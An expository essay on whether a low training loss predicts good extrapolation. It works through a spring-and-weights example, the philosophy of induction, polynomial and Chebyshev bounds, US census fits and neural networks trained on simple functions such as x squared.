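# Whether a low training loss predicts good extrapolation

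## What a fitting loss measures and what extrapolation requires

Extrapolation is prediction outside the range of the data used to fit a model. An engineer who has loaded a beam with up to one tonne and estimates how far it will sag under two is extrapolating, and so is a demographer who extends a population curve past the last census. To fit a model, the analyst picks a type of formula and adjusts the numbers in it until its predictions are close to the known answers. The analyst can compute immediately how close they are. Often the analyst most wants to know how close the predictions will be outside the range, but nobody can measure that until new data arrive.

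Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and philosophers have all asked how well a model's fit to its training data predicts its accuracy outside the range of that data. A good fit alone does not guarantee such accuracy, but it can be strong evidence when combined with the right knowledge of the process that produced the data.

### A spring and five weights

Regression is the fitting of a formula that predicts a number from other numbers. Take an invented example. An experimenter hangs weights from a spring and reads off a ruler how far it stretches. Forces of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple) stretch it by 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8 and 10.0 centimetres. The experimenter decides on a straight line and needs a way to compare one line with another. The usual choice is the mean squared error,

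$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a force, $y_i$ the stretch measured at that force, $f(x_i)$ the stretch that the line predicts, and $n$ the number of readings. The line with the smallest mean squared error here is $f(x) = 0.09 + 1.97x$. It misses the five readings by 0.04, 0.13, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.06 cm, and the average of the squared misses is 0.018 cm².

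A loss is any number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the known answers, such as the mean squared error. The training loss is the loss on the data used for the fit, which is 0.018 for this line. Suppose the experimenter also took readings at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 newtons (2.9, 5.2, 6.9 and 9.1 cm) and kept them out of the fit. The line's mean squared error on those readings is 0.021. This is its held-out error, which is the error on unseen data from the same source and range.

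Now the experimenter hangs 10 newtons on the spring. The line predicts 19.8 cm. If the spring stretches to 20.1 cm, the squared error is about 0.1. If the metal has begun to give way and the spring stretches to 26.0 cm, the squared error is about 39, roughly two thousand times the training loss. Both are extrapolation errors, meaning errors on inputs outside the range or kind that the fitted data cover. The line, its training loss and its held-out error are the same in both cases.

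A training loss can also be too low. Suppose the spring stretches by exactly 2 cm per newton, and ruler readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.14 cm. The true relation then has a training loss of 0.020 on the five readings, because the readings are slightly off. This random error sets a noise floor, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach on fresh data. A model can get below the floor on the data used to fit it, and the fitted line already does, slightly. A fourth-degree polynomial has five adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all five readings and bring the training loss to zero.

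| Function | Training loss (cm²) | Held-out error (cm²) | Predicted stretch at 10 newtons (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True relation, 2 cm per newton | 0.020 | 0.018 | 20.0 |
| Fitted straight line | 0.018 | 0.021 | 19.8 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0 | 0.064 | 250.5 |

The polynomial bends to fit the errors in the ruler readings as well as the spring's behavior, which statisticians call overfitting. Held-out readings reveal this because their errors are new, so having fitted the old errors doesn't help the curve predict them. A held-out error near the noise floor therefore rules out serious overfitting, given enough held-out readings (four is not many). But all those readings lie between 1 and 5 newtons, so the mean squared error on them would be the same whatever the spring did at 10 newtons.

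### Where the range ends

With a single input, the range is an interval, and it is easy to see whether 10 lies between 1 and 5. With several inputs, the equivalent of the interval is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the standard definition, which calls a prediction interpolation if its input is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

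This works well in two or three dimensions but gives odd results in a hundred because, as David Krueger and colleagues note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), the volume of a high-dimensional body concentrates near its boundary. In a ball with $d$ dimensions, the share of the volume in the outer tenth of the radius is $1 - 0.9^d$, which is 27% for $d = 3$ and 99.997% for $d = 100$. Almost every point is close to the edge, so a new point usually falls outside the hull of the old ones even when it comes from the same source.

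Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem on how many points it takes before a new point is likely to fall inside their hull. For points spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball, the number must exceed roughly $2^{d/2}/d$, which at 100 dimensions is about eleven trillion. They also passed ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, through a trained recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, and measured what share of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share was 90% using 10 of the 512 numbers, 26% using 20, and 1% using 30. They concluded that such networks nearly always extrapolate, and that since the networks perform well anyway, whether a network is interpolating or extrapolating is a poor guide to its performance.

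Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot accepted the geometry but disputed the conclusion. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), Bonnasse-Gahot took image classifiers whose last internal layer has 128 units and compressed the activity of that layer. Eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in this compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull. The two results are compatible because hull membership depends on the coordinates. For example, a new point on a circle can lie between two old ones when measured by angle, but in the plane it lies off the straight segment that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. For inputs with many dimensions, it is therefore more useful to measure how much a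 new case differs from the fitted data, which hull membership does only crudely.

Toby Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the word hyperpolation for a further case, prediction in a direction along which the data never varied. If the experimenter took all five readings at 20 °C, predicting how the spring behaves at 60 °C would be hyperpolation, because the readings vary in force but not in temperature.

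### Many functions with one loss

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a conclusion when the evidence is compatible with several different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2009) gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Curve fitting has a severe form of the same problem.

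1. Take any fitted function $f$, with whatever training loss it has.
2. Choose a function $h$ that is zero throughout the training range and takes any values at all outside it.
3. Let $g = f + h$. Inside the range $g$ and $f$ make the same predictions, so they have the same training loss and the same held-out error.
4. Outside the range they differ by $h$, which was a free choice. Neither loss gives any reason to prefer $f$ to $g$.

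For the spring, let $h(x) = 0.25(x-5)^2$ beyond 5 newtons. The resulting curve is a straight line as far as 5 newtons, then bends gently upward without a corner. It predicts 26.0 cm at 10 newtons, which matches the overstretched spring. With −0.79 in place of 0.25, the prediction at 10 newtons is almost exactly zero.

A single formula can also fit the data and extrapolate badly, without being stitched together from two pieces. One example is the fitted line plus the term $-0.00131(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)(x-5)$. The term is zero at each of the five forces, so the training loss stays at 0.018. Between those forces it shifts the line by at most 0.005 cm, far too little to read off a ruler, but at 10 newtons it cancels the whole predicted stretch. The function's held-out error is 0.020, slightly better than the line's 0.021.

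Some fitting methods add a complexity penalty to the loss, which can distinguish between the two functions. But this penalty reflects the analyst's preference rather than an additional measurement of the spring.

### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

David Hume made the same argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He asked why anyone expects the next loaf of bread to nourish because earlier loaves did. Past experience gives direct information only about the loaves already eaten. To extend it to a new loaf, a person has to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that pure logic cannot justify this assumption, since it "implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". He also argued that justifying it from experience would be circular, because concluding that the assumption will keep holding from the fact that it has held so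 far already relies on the assumption.

Hume held that custom leads people to infer the future from the past, and he did not advise them to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes a continuing dispute over how sceptical a conclusion he meant to draw. Some scholars read him as denying that such inferences have any justification, and others as making the psychological claim that reasoning does not produce them. On either reading, a curve's agreement with past data, however extensive, does not entail that it will agree with the next case.

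Two centuries later, Nelson Goodman pointed out in *The New Riddle of Induction* that even if people do project past regularities, Hume's answer doesn't explain which ones. He wrote, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." As an example, he defined a new word, "grue", which applies to a thing examined before some time $t$ if it is green, and to any other thing if it is blue. Every emerald examined before $t$ has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations give incompatible predictions for emeralds first examined after $t$.

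Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the starting vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise.

The same reversal works on the spring. We can define the adjusted stretch as the ordinary stretch for forces up to 5 newtons, and as the ordinary stretch minus $0.25(x-5)^2$ above that, where $x$ is the force in newtons. The curving function then becomes a straight line when plotted in adjusted stretch, and the straight line becomes a curve. Nobody would measure stretch this way, but the five readings are the same in both measures, so the reason for preferring ordinary stretch has to come from something other than the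 data.

### What background knowledge adds

Elliott Sober put the puzzle into the language of probability in *No Model, No Inference*. By Bayes's theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after some data $D$ are

$$\frac{P(f\mid D)}{P(g\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid f)}{P(D\mid g)} \times \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}.$$

Both emerald hypotheses imply that the emeralds examined so far are green, so the middle ratio is 1 and the observations leave the odds unchanged. The same holds for curves with equal training losses. If the ruler's errors are normally distributed, the probability of the readings given a function depends only on that function's training loss. Equal losses therefore make the middle ratio 1, and any preference between the straight line and its rivals must have existed before the readings were taken.

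Sober also shows that past success can make a theory more probable without making its predictions more probable. Suppose two balls are drawn, each independently as likely to be red as green. If the first is green, the probability that both are green rises from 0.25 to 0.5, but the probability that the second is green stays at 0.5. The hypothesis that both are green becomes more probable only because half of it is now known to be true. A curve that fits well inside the training range may likewise have become more credible only because part of it has been checked. The fit is evidence about values outside the range only if something connects the two regions. Sober suggests that a process could connect them: if emeralds share a microstructure and microstructure determines colour, then the colour of one emerald is evidence about the colour of another.

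Harold Jeffreys, in *Theory of Probability*, appealed to simplicity instead. He conceded that deductive logic cannot justify choosing the simplest law that fits, but said scientists choose it because it is the most likely to predict correctly, and sailors trust their ships to planetary tables computed on that basis. He held that the rules of such reasoning come before experience and are not claims about the world. Sober doubts that anyone can assign objective probabilities in advance like this, and traces the preference for "green" to substantive beliefs about emeralds. The spring example supports Sober, at least in part. A rule that favours simplicity selects a straight line both for the spring that holds and for the one that gives way, while an engineer who knows the steel can tell the two apart. One bad spring does not refute Jeffreys, though, because he claimed only that simple laws are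 more likely to be right.

Hooke's law is the relevant knowledge. A spring stretches in proportion to the force within its elastic range, where it returns to its original length once the weight comes off. If 10 newtons lies within that range, the law rules out the curves before any fitting, and only straight lines remain. Readings with a scatter of 0.14 cm then fix the line well enough to predict 19.8 cm at 10 newtons with a standard error of about 0.3 cm. Proportionality also means that no force gives no stretch, and a line forced through zero predicts 19.9 cm with a standard error of about 0.2 cm.

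Here a low training loss is evidence about what happens at 10 newtons. If the readings had scattered ten times as widely, the training loss would have been about a hundred times larger and the standard error of the first prediction would have been about 3 cm. A high loss can rule out a type of function without any background knowledge. The best horizontal line, which assumes that force makes no difference, has a training loss of 7.8 against a noise floor of 0.02. This is misspecification, which means that no function of the chosen type is right. Fitting can also decide between types of formula when knowledge of the source has left only a few. If the candidates were a straight line and a cosine wave that never rises above 1, the first reading of 2.1 cm would almost settle the choice in favor of the line.

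Engineers learned Hooke's law, and the point at which it fails, by stretching other springs, and they assume that this one will behave like those. That assumption is still open to Hume's question, but it is much narrower than assuming that curves in general continue, and a workshop can test it. If tests on springs of the same make put the elastic limit at 12 newtons, the prediction for 10 is a good one, but if they put it at 7, the prediction is worthless, even though the five readings and the loss of 0.018 are the same in both cases.

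## Polynomials fitted on a short interval

An overstretched spring changes its behavior, but a low training loss can mislead even when the relation stays the same outside the training range. A formula may have the wrong shape overall and still match a short stretch of the relation. Or it may have the right shape but be slightly off, with an error that grows quickly outside the training range. We can work through both problems by hand with polynomials, which are sums of powers such as $4 + 2x - x^3$. The highest power is the polynomial's degree, so this one has degree 3.

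### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$, and an analyst who has settled on a straight line has exact readings everywhere between 0 and 1. The line with the lowest mean squared error is $x - \tfrac16$. It differs from the truth by $x^2 - x + \tfrac16$, and its training loss is

$$\int_0^1 \left(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\right)^2 dx = \frac{1}{180} \approx 0.0056.$$

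The least-squares line for $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 is $y = x - 1/6$. Its training loss, the mean squared error over that interval, is 1/180, and it is never off by more than 0.17 there. At $x = 3$, however, the line gives 2.83, while the true value is 9. The squared error at that point is 38, nearly 7,000 times the training loss. Testing the line on held-out points between 0 and 1 would not have revealed this problem, because its average loss on them is also 1/180.

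The best line for the same relation on the interval from 2 to 3 is $5x - 6.17$, with a slope of 5 instead of 1. Its training loss is again exactly 1/180. It gives 8.83 at $x = 3$, which is now inside the training range, but −6.17 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 0.

This is typical of misspecification. When no function in the model class is right, the best fit depends on where the data lie. A quadratic fit would have given $x^2$ on either interval. An analyst can check for misspecification without leaving the training range by fitting each half of the data separately. On the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1, the best line has a slope of 0.5, and on the upper half it has a slope of 1.5.

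Noise can hide the difference, though. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it alone produces an expected loss of 0.09, and the wrong formula raises this only to about 0.096. Twenty readings would seldom be enough to detect that increase.

Fitting a line to $x^2$ on a shorter interval lowers the training loss but can make extrapolation worse. The best line on an interval of width $w$ has a training loss of $w^4/180$, so shrinking the interval from $[0, 1]$ to $[0, 0.1]$ divides the loss by ten thousand. The new line is almost flat and predicts 0.30 at $x = 3$, which is further from the true value of 9 than the 2.83 predicted by the line fitted on $[0, 1]$. Neural networks trained on $x^2$ can also extrapolate badly, since their design also determines what they predict outside the training interval.

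### The right formula with a small error

Now suppose the truth is a polynomial of degree $n$ and the analyst fits a polynomial of degree $n$, so there is no misspecification. Rescale the training range to run from −1 to 1. If fit and truth differ by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere in that range, then at a point $x$ outside it they can differ by as much as $\varepsilon$ times $|T_n(x)|$, and no more. Here $T_n$ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $n$, which swings between −1 and 1 inside the range and climbs steeply outside it. For $x > 1$,

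$$T_n(x) = \frac{\zeta^n + \zeta^{-n}}{2}, \qquad \zeta = x + \sqrt{x^2 - 1}.$$

| Degree | Factor at $x = 1.1$ | Factor at $x = 1.5$ | Factor at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 42 | 7,563.5 | 22,619,537 |

The point 1.5 lies outside the data's range by only a quarter of the range's length. An error of 0.001 inside the range can grow at that point to 0.009 for a cubic and 7.6 for a polynomial of degree 10.

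The bound follows from counting crossings. Let $p$ be the difference between fit and truth, and suppose that $p(x_0) > \varepsilon T_n(x_0)$ at some point $x_0 > 1$. The Chebyshev polynomial $T_n$ can then be scaled by a constant so that it equals $p$ at $x_0$. Within the fitting interval, the scaled curve has $n+1$ extremes, which alternate between values above $\varepsilon$ and below $-\varepsilon$. Since $p$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero there, the two curves must cross between each neighboring pair of extremes, which gives $n$ crossings. They also meet at $x_0$, so they agree at $n+1$ points. But two different polynomials of degree $n$ can agree at no more than $n$ points, so $p(x_0)$ cannot be that large.

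This factor guarantees a limit on the error outside the training range, although people usually cite it as a warning against high degrees. An analyst who knows that the truth is a cubic, and who needs an error below 0.1 at $x = 1.5$, can be certain of it if the worst error inside the range is below 0.011. For degree 10, the same certainty requires a worst error below 0.000013, which is demanding, but a good enough fit meets it. A fit is stable when a small error inside the training range stays small outside it, and here the degree and the distance together determine how stable the fit is.

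The guarantee needs the worst-case error, which is the largest gap between fit and truth anywhere in the range. The mean squared error is an average, so it can be small even when the largest gap is not. For example, a function that is off by 1 on a hundredth of the range and exact elsewhere has a mean squared error of only 0.01. With polynomials, a large error can't be confined to quite so small a part of the range. If the root-mean-square gap (the square root of the mean squared gap) over the whole range is $\delta$, then the largest gap for degree $n$ is at most $(n+1)\delta$. A cubic with a root-mean-square gap of 0.001 is therefore within 0.036 of the truth at $x = 1.5$. For degree 10 the bound is 83, which is too large to be useful.

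The training loss is a less direct guide to extrapolation than the error over the whole interval, because it compares the fit with noisy readings at a limited number of points. A polynomial can pass through every reading and still be far from the truth between them. In Runge's phenomenon, the standard example, polynomials through equally spaced points can oscillate more and more wildly near the ends of the interval as their degree rises. These errors occur inside the interval, so held-out readings there would expose them.

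### Smooth functions of one variable

Few real relations are exactly polynomials. In *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) made the weaker assumption that the function is analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly around every point. Exponentials, sine waves and fractions such as $1/(1+x^2)$ are analytic. A curve that joins a straight line to a parabola is not, so the assumption rules out the simplest of the rival functions that share a training loss but differ outside the training range.

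How far one can extrapolate depends on how smooth the function is. Demanet and Townsend measure smoothness in the complex plane, using an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 whose half-length and half-width add up to $\rho$. They assume that the function is analytic and bounded by some constant $Q$ inside the ellipse. A larger $\rho$ means a smoother function. The ellipse crosses the real line at $(\rho + 1/\rho)/2$, and extrapolation can reach up to that point.

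The analyst has equally spaced readings between −1 and 1, each off by at most $\varepsilon$, and fits a polynomial by least squares. Raising its degree $M$ has two opposite effects at a point $x$ outside. The part of the function that the polynomial leaves out shrinks like $(\zeta/\rho)^M$, while the effect of the errors in the readings grows like $\varepsilon\zeta^M$, which is the Chebyshev factor again. The best compromise is a degree of about $\log(Q/\varepsilon)/\log\rho$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the error is then

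$$\frac{Q}{1 - \zeta/\rho}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{\log \zeta}{\log \rho}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ falls from 1 at the edge of the data, where the error is proportional to $\varepsilon$, to 0 at the limit of the reach.

The function $1/(1+x^2)$, for example, is smooth for every real $x$ but becomes infinite at the imaginary number $i$, which limits $\rho$ to 2.41 and the reach to 1.41. If the readings are accurate to one part in a million, the error, leaving constants aside, is about 0.001 at $x = 1.1$, 0.02 at 1.2 and 0.14 at 1.3. Making the prediction at 1.2 ten times more accurate would require readings about 2,500 times more accurate.

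Demanet and Townsend also proved that no method, polynomial or otherwise, can improve on this rate. They constructed a function that satisfies the assumptions and stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero throughout the range, but grows outside it as fast as the bound allows. No method can distinguish this function from zero using data with errors of size $\varepsilon$. Once there are enough readings, taking more doesn't help against errors of this kind, though it does help if the errors are random and independent, because they then average out.

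All of this depends on knowing $\rho$ and $Q$, and finite, imperfect data from inside the range cannot establish either. Adding $0.000001/(1.2 - x)$ to any function changes it by at most 0.000005 between −1 and 1, but makes it infinite at 1.2. An analyst who assumes a $\rho$ of 2.41 assumes that the function contains no such term. Physical theory can sometimes justify that assumption, as Hooke's law justified the straight line for the spring.

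The result also explains why the straight line failed on $x^2$, even though that function is analytic everywhere and easy to extrapolate. Demanet and Townsend's method raises the polynomial's degree as the readings become more accurate, but the analyst who fitted the line kept the degree at 1 despite having perfect readings.

### Functions of many variables

Most models in science have many inputs. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) extends the theory to any number of them, including infinitely many. The usual guarantees in machine learning take the error on data like the training data and add a term for how far the new inputs lie from the old. That term stays the same however low the loss goes, so the paper uses a multiplying factor instead. For a suitable model class, the largest gap between two models outside the range is at most a constant times their root-mean-square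 gap inside it, so driving down the error inside the range also drives down the error outside it. The Chebyshev factor plays this role for polynomials in one variable.

They assume that the function is analytic in every input, with an ellipse for each. The function may be less smooth in some inputs than in others. Each input $i$ has a weight $b_i$, which is larger where the function is less smooth, and the function must be analytic for every choice of ellipses whose half-lengths $a_i$ satisfy

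$$\sum_i b_i\,(a_i - 1) \le B$$

for a fixed budget $B$. The training inputs are spread evenly over the cube in which every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The aim is to predict throughout a larger cube in which every coordinate runs from $-\omega$ to $\omega$. This works if the weights fall off fast enough and

$$\zeta(\omega)^{2/p - 1} < 1 + \frac{B}{\sum_i b_i}$$

for some $p$ between 0 and 1. With $m$ exact readings, the worst error anywhere in the larger cube then shrinks like $m^{-(1/p - 1)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

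A larger $p$ lets the cube extend further but makes the error fall more slowly. Suppose the ratio on the right is 7. With $p = 1/2$, the error falls in proportion to $1/m$ and the cube can extend to 1.25. With $p = 2/3$, the error falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, but the cube can extend to 1.59. If the function is smooth enough in its later inputs, the range for those inputs can grow without limit. When the readings are off by up to $\chi$, the guaranteed accuracy is again a fractional power of $\chi$, about $\chi^{2/3}$ for $p = 1/2$.

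Adcock and colleagues call one consequence a "blessing of high dimensionality". In one dimension, the error inside the range falls exponentially as the degree rises, but an analyst who wants stable extrapolation has to give up that rate. With many inputs, the error inside the range falls more slowly, as a power of $m$, and the error in the larger cube falls as the same power.

In the experiments, extrapolation improved with more data even beyond the range the theory covers. For a function of 32 inputs that is analytic out to 3, the theory's condition covers cubes only up to 1.343, but the error of a polynomial fit still fell steadily with more data at 1.6 and 1.8. Ordinary neural networks were also trained on a standard six-input engineering formula for a circuit. Their error fell with the amount of data $m$ like $m^{-0.4}$ inside the training range and like $m^{-0.19}$ in a cube extending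 to 1.3. At those rates, a hundred times more data divides the error by 6.3 inside and by 2.4 outside.

The proofs cover only specially built networks and polynomial families that would be impractical to compute, and the analyst has to choose $\omega$ in advance. Adcock and colleagues call analyticity a strong assumption that many scientific problems do not meet.

### The United States census

A country's population follows no known polynomial, and there are few data points. Cleve Moler, who wrote the first version of MATLAB, has used the US census as an exercise in extrapolation for some sixty years. *Anticipating Official U.S. Census for 2020* (Moler, 2020) uses the twelve counts from 1900 to 2010 to predict the next one. The 2020 census counted 331.4 million people (Moler, 2024, *A Sixty-Year Old Program for Predicting the Future*). In the table below, the predictions for degrees 2, 3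 and 4 are Moler's, and the other rows come from least-squares fits to the same counts. All figures are in millions.

| Degree | Root-mean-square error on the 12 counts | Prediction for 2020 | Error in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.05 | 314.4 | −17 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 342.0 | +11 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 341.1 | +10 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 332.1 | +1 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 348.1 | +17 |
| 6 | 2.32 | 352.7 | +21 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 268.0 | −63 |
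| 8 | 1.30 | 181.7 | −150 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 508.8 | +177 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −345.9 | −677 |
| 11 | 0 | −1,488.9 | −1,820 |

The training loss is useful at the top of the table, where the straight line fits much worse than the quadratic and also predicts worse. From degree 4 on, the fit keeps improving but the predictions mostly get worse, until the polynomial that fits perfectly predicts a population of minus 1.5 billion. Moler points out in *Fitting and Extrapolating U.S. Census Data* that this curve falls below zero late in 2014.

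In the last row, a polynomial of degree 11 through twelve equally spaced counts predicts the next one as 12 times the 2010 count, minus 66 times the 2000 count, plus 220 times the 1990 count, and so on. Ignoring signs, the largest weight is 924, on the 1960 count, and the twelve weights add up to 4,095. A change of one million in the 1960 count would therefore move the prediction by 924 million. The Chebyshev factor for the same degree and distance is only about 345, because it applies when the error is small throughout the range, not just on the twelve census dates.

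Demanet and Townsend give a rule for avoiding this. With $N+1$ equally spaced readings, the degree should be at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N}$, although they note that degrees up to $2\sqrt{N}$ behave much the same in practice. For twelve counts, the strict limit is degree 1 and the loose limit is degree 6. The predictions in the table are badly wrong from degree 7 upward.

The quartic was almost exactly right for 2020 and the cubic was 10 million out, but the cubic was closer for 2010. Luck explains these results better than any merit in either degree. MathWorks' *Predicting the US Population* fits the counts from 1910 to 2000 and extrapolates to 2010, when the census found 308.7 million. The cubic gives 309.2 million and the quartic, which fits the data better, gives 304.4 million.

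Analysts often report the fit as $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the training loss to the variance of the data. A perfect fit has an $R^2$ of 1, and even the straight line reaches 0.98 on the census. In *R-squared. Is Bigger Better?*, Moler describes watching teams in a high-school modeling competition use $R^2$ to justify extrapolation. $R^2$ only rescales the training loss, so it adds no information about 2020.

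A formula with some theory behind it is a better choice, but it can still extrapolate poorly. Populations tend to grow in proportion to their size until something holds them back, which leads to the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling. Moler's logistic fit predicted 339.6 million for 2020, about 8 million too high. Its long-run forecast is much less certain. Moler found a ceiling of 756 million with counts up to 2010, and 656 million with the 2020 count included. For the Gompertz curve, a similar S-shape, the ceiling fell from 4.3 billion to 2.1 billion. Some of the change may come from a different fitting criterion, but in both versions the ceiling is far above every count used in the fit.

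## Neural networks trained on simple known functions

Researchers study how neural networks extrapolate by training them on simple functions such as $x^2$. Because they know the right answer for every input, they can compute the extrapolation error at any distance from the data. Far outside the training range, a network's predictions depend mainly on the simple units that make it up, whereas a polynomial follows its highest power.

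### Straight pieces that never end

A feedforward network passes its input through one or more layers of units. With a single input $x$ and one layer of $n$ units, its output is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i x + b_i).$$

Unit $i$ multiplies the input by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b_i$ and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to the result. The network multiplies each unit's value by another weight $a_i$, then adds up the products and a constant $c$. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the weights and constants in small steps to lower the training loss. A network with 64 units has 193 weights and constants in total.

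Three common types of unit differ only in $\sigma$:

| Unit | $\sigma(z)$ | When $z$ is very negative | When $z$ is very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 0 | $z$ |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | close to 0 | close to 1 |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | close to 0 | close to $z$ |

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, which makes GELU a smoothed version of ReLU.

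A ReLU unit bends at one point, $x = -b_i/w_i$, and is straight on either side of it. The sum of 64 such units therefore has at most 65 straight pieces. No unit switches on or off beyond the outermost bends, so the function continues in a straight line on each side. For example, $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ equals $|x|$, which has a slope of −1 everywhere to the left of zero and 1 everywhere to the right. Extra layers allow more bends, but still a finite number.

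The design doesn't determine where a ReLU network's last linear piece begins, and the outermost bend could lie far beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore studied the effect of training in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They proved that along any line out from the origin, the slope of a trained ReLU network approaches a constant, and comes within $\epsilon$ of it at a distance proportional to $1/\epsilon$. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, in the idealized case of infinitely many hidden units and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes, the predictions became straight almost as soon as the training range ended, and straight lines fitted to them outside that range always had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

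Such networks can't continue most curved functions beyond the training data, and those that Xu and colleagues trained on quadratics, cosines and square roots extrapolated badly. Networks trained on linear functions extrapolated well if the data covered enough directions, but the error was much larger when the researchers held one input constant or kept some inputs negative. In the same idealized setting, if the training inputs surround the origin, so that every direction contains some of them, the network approaches the true linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows.

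Even with a single input, the accuracy of extrapolation can depend on its direction. If the true relation is $y = x$ and all the data lie between 1 and 2, then $x$ and $\max(0, x)$ both fit perfectly. A ReLU network can produce either function. Both functions agree above 2, but at $x = -5$ the first gives −5 and the second gives 0.

### Three networks fitted to a parabola

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks on $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them between −6 and 6. Each network had one layer of 64 units, which were ReLU in the first network, sigmoid in the second and GELU in the third. All three fitted the parabola almost exactly within the training range but departed from it outside that range.

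To the right of the data, the ReLU network continued roughly along the line $6x - 9$, which is tangent to the parabola at $x = 3$. The gap between the line and the parabola is $x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2$, the square of the distance from the edge of the data. At $x = 6$, the line gives 27 instead of 36.

A closer fit would hardly have improved the extrapolation. Suppose a ReLU network joins points on the parabola with 12 straight pieces of equal width. Its training loss is 0.002, and it predicts 25.5 at $x = 6$. With 600 pieces, the training loss is about six million times lower, but the prediction only rises to 27.0. As the fit improves, the slope of the last piece approaches 6, while the parabola keeps getting steeper and rises above any line with that slope. More data doesn't solve this problem either. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points for 12-unit networks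 from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell by a factor of about eight. This was mostly because the bends were in better places, and the networks still consisted of straight pieces.

The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The sigmoid units flatten as the input grows, so their sum eventually flattens too. Its final height depends on the output weights of the units that end up close to 1, and has no particular connection with 9, the value of $x^2$ at the edge of the data.

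The trained GELU network grew on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and is flat on the other. A unit grows to the right if its input weight is positive and to the left if it is negative. The network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, and their slopes added up to 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks with between 4 and 128 units, 14 grew on both sides. In the remaining one, every input weight was positive, so it flattened on the left.

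Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network stayed closer to the parabola than the other two, because its two straight arms happen to approximate the curve fairly well over that range. A test that stopped at 6 would have made it look like the best extrapolator, although its error eventually grows without limit while the sigmoid network's output stays bounded.

### Whether the function is in reach and whether the data identify it

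Rocha and colleagues contrast $x^2$ with $|x|$. They say a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers $|x|$ and extrapolates it with essentially no error. They also describe a sawtooth with fifty teeth, which a ReLU network can reproduce exactly, but a network trained on only three of the teeth does not reproduce the other forty-seven.

They explain these results with two conditions. Representability means that the true function is in the model class, the set of functions that the network can produce. Observability means that the data determine which function in that class is the true one. The parabola fails on representability, since a finite number of straight pieces can't form a curve. The sawtooth is representable but fails on observability, because most of its corners lie where there are no data. With $|x|$, the training range includes the only corner and part of each arm,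 so extending the arms gives the right answer.

Rocha and colleagues give no measurements for $|x|$ or the sawtooth, but Xu and colleagues tested a function similar to $|x|$, the sum of the absolute values of several inputs. Their ReLU networks extrapolated it correctly with suitable settings for size and training. The settings matter because meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that training will find the right function.

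A network can fit its training data perfectly and still extrapolate badly. For example, a network that has learned $|x|$ between −3 and 3 may also contain the unit $\max(0, x - 10)$. Gradient descent would never change that unit, because it is zero on every training input, and the network's output would turn sharply upward at 10. The experiments of Xu and colleagues suggest that trained networks seldom bend much outside the data. This is an inductive bias, a tendency to learn one function rather than others that fit equally well. It helps extrapolation when the true function continues in a straight line but hurts it when the function is a sawtooth.

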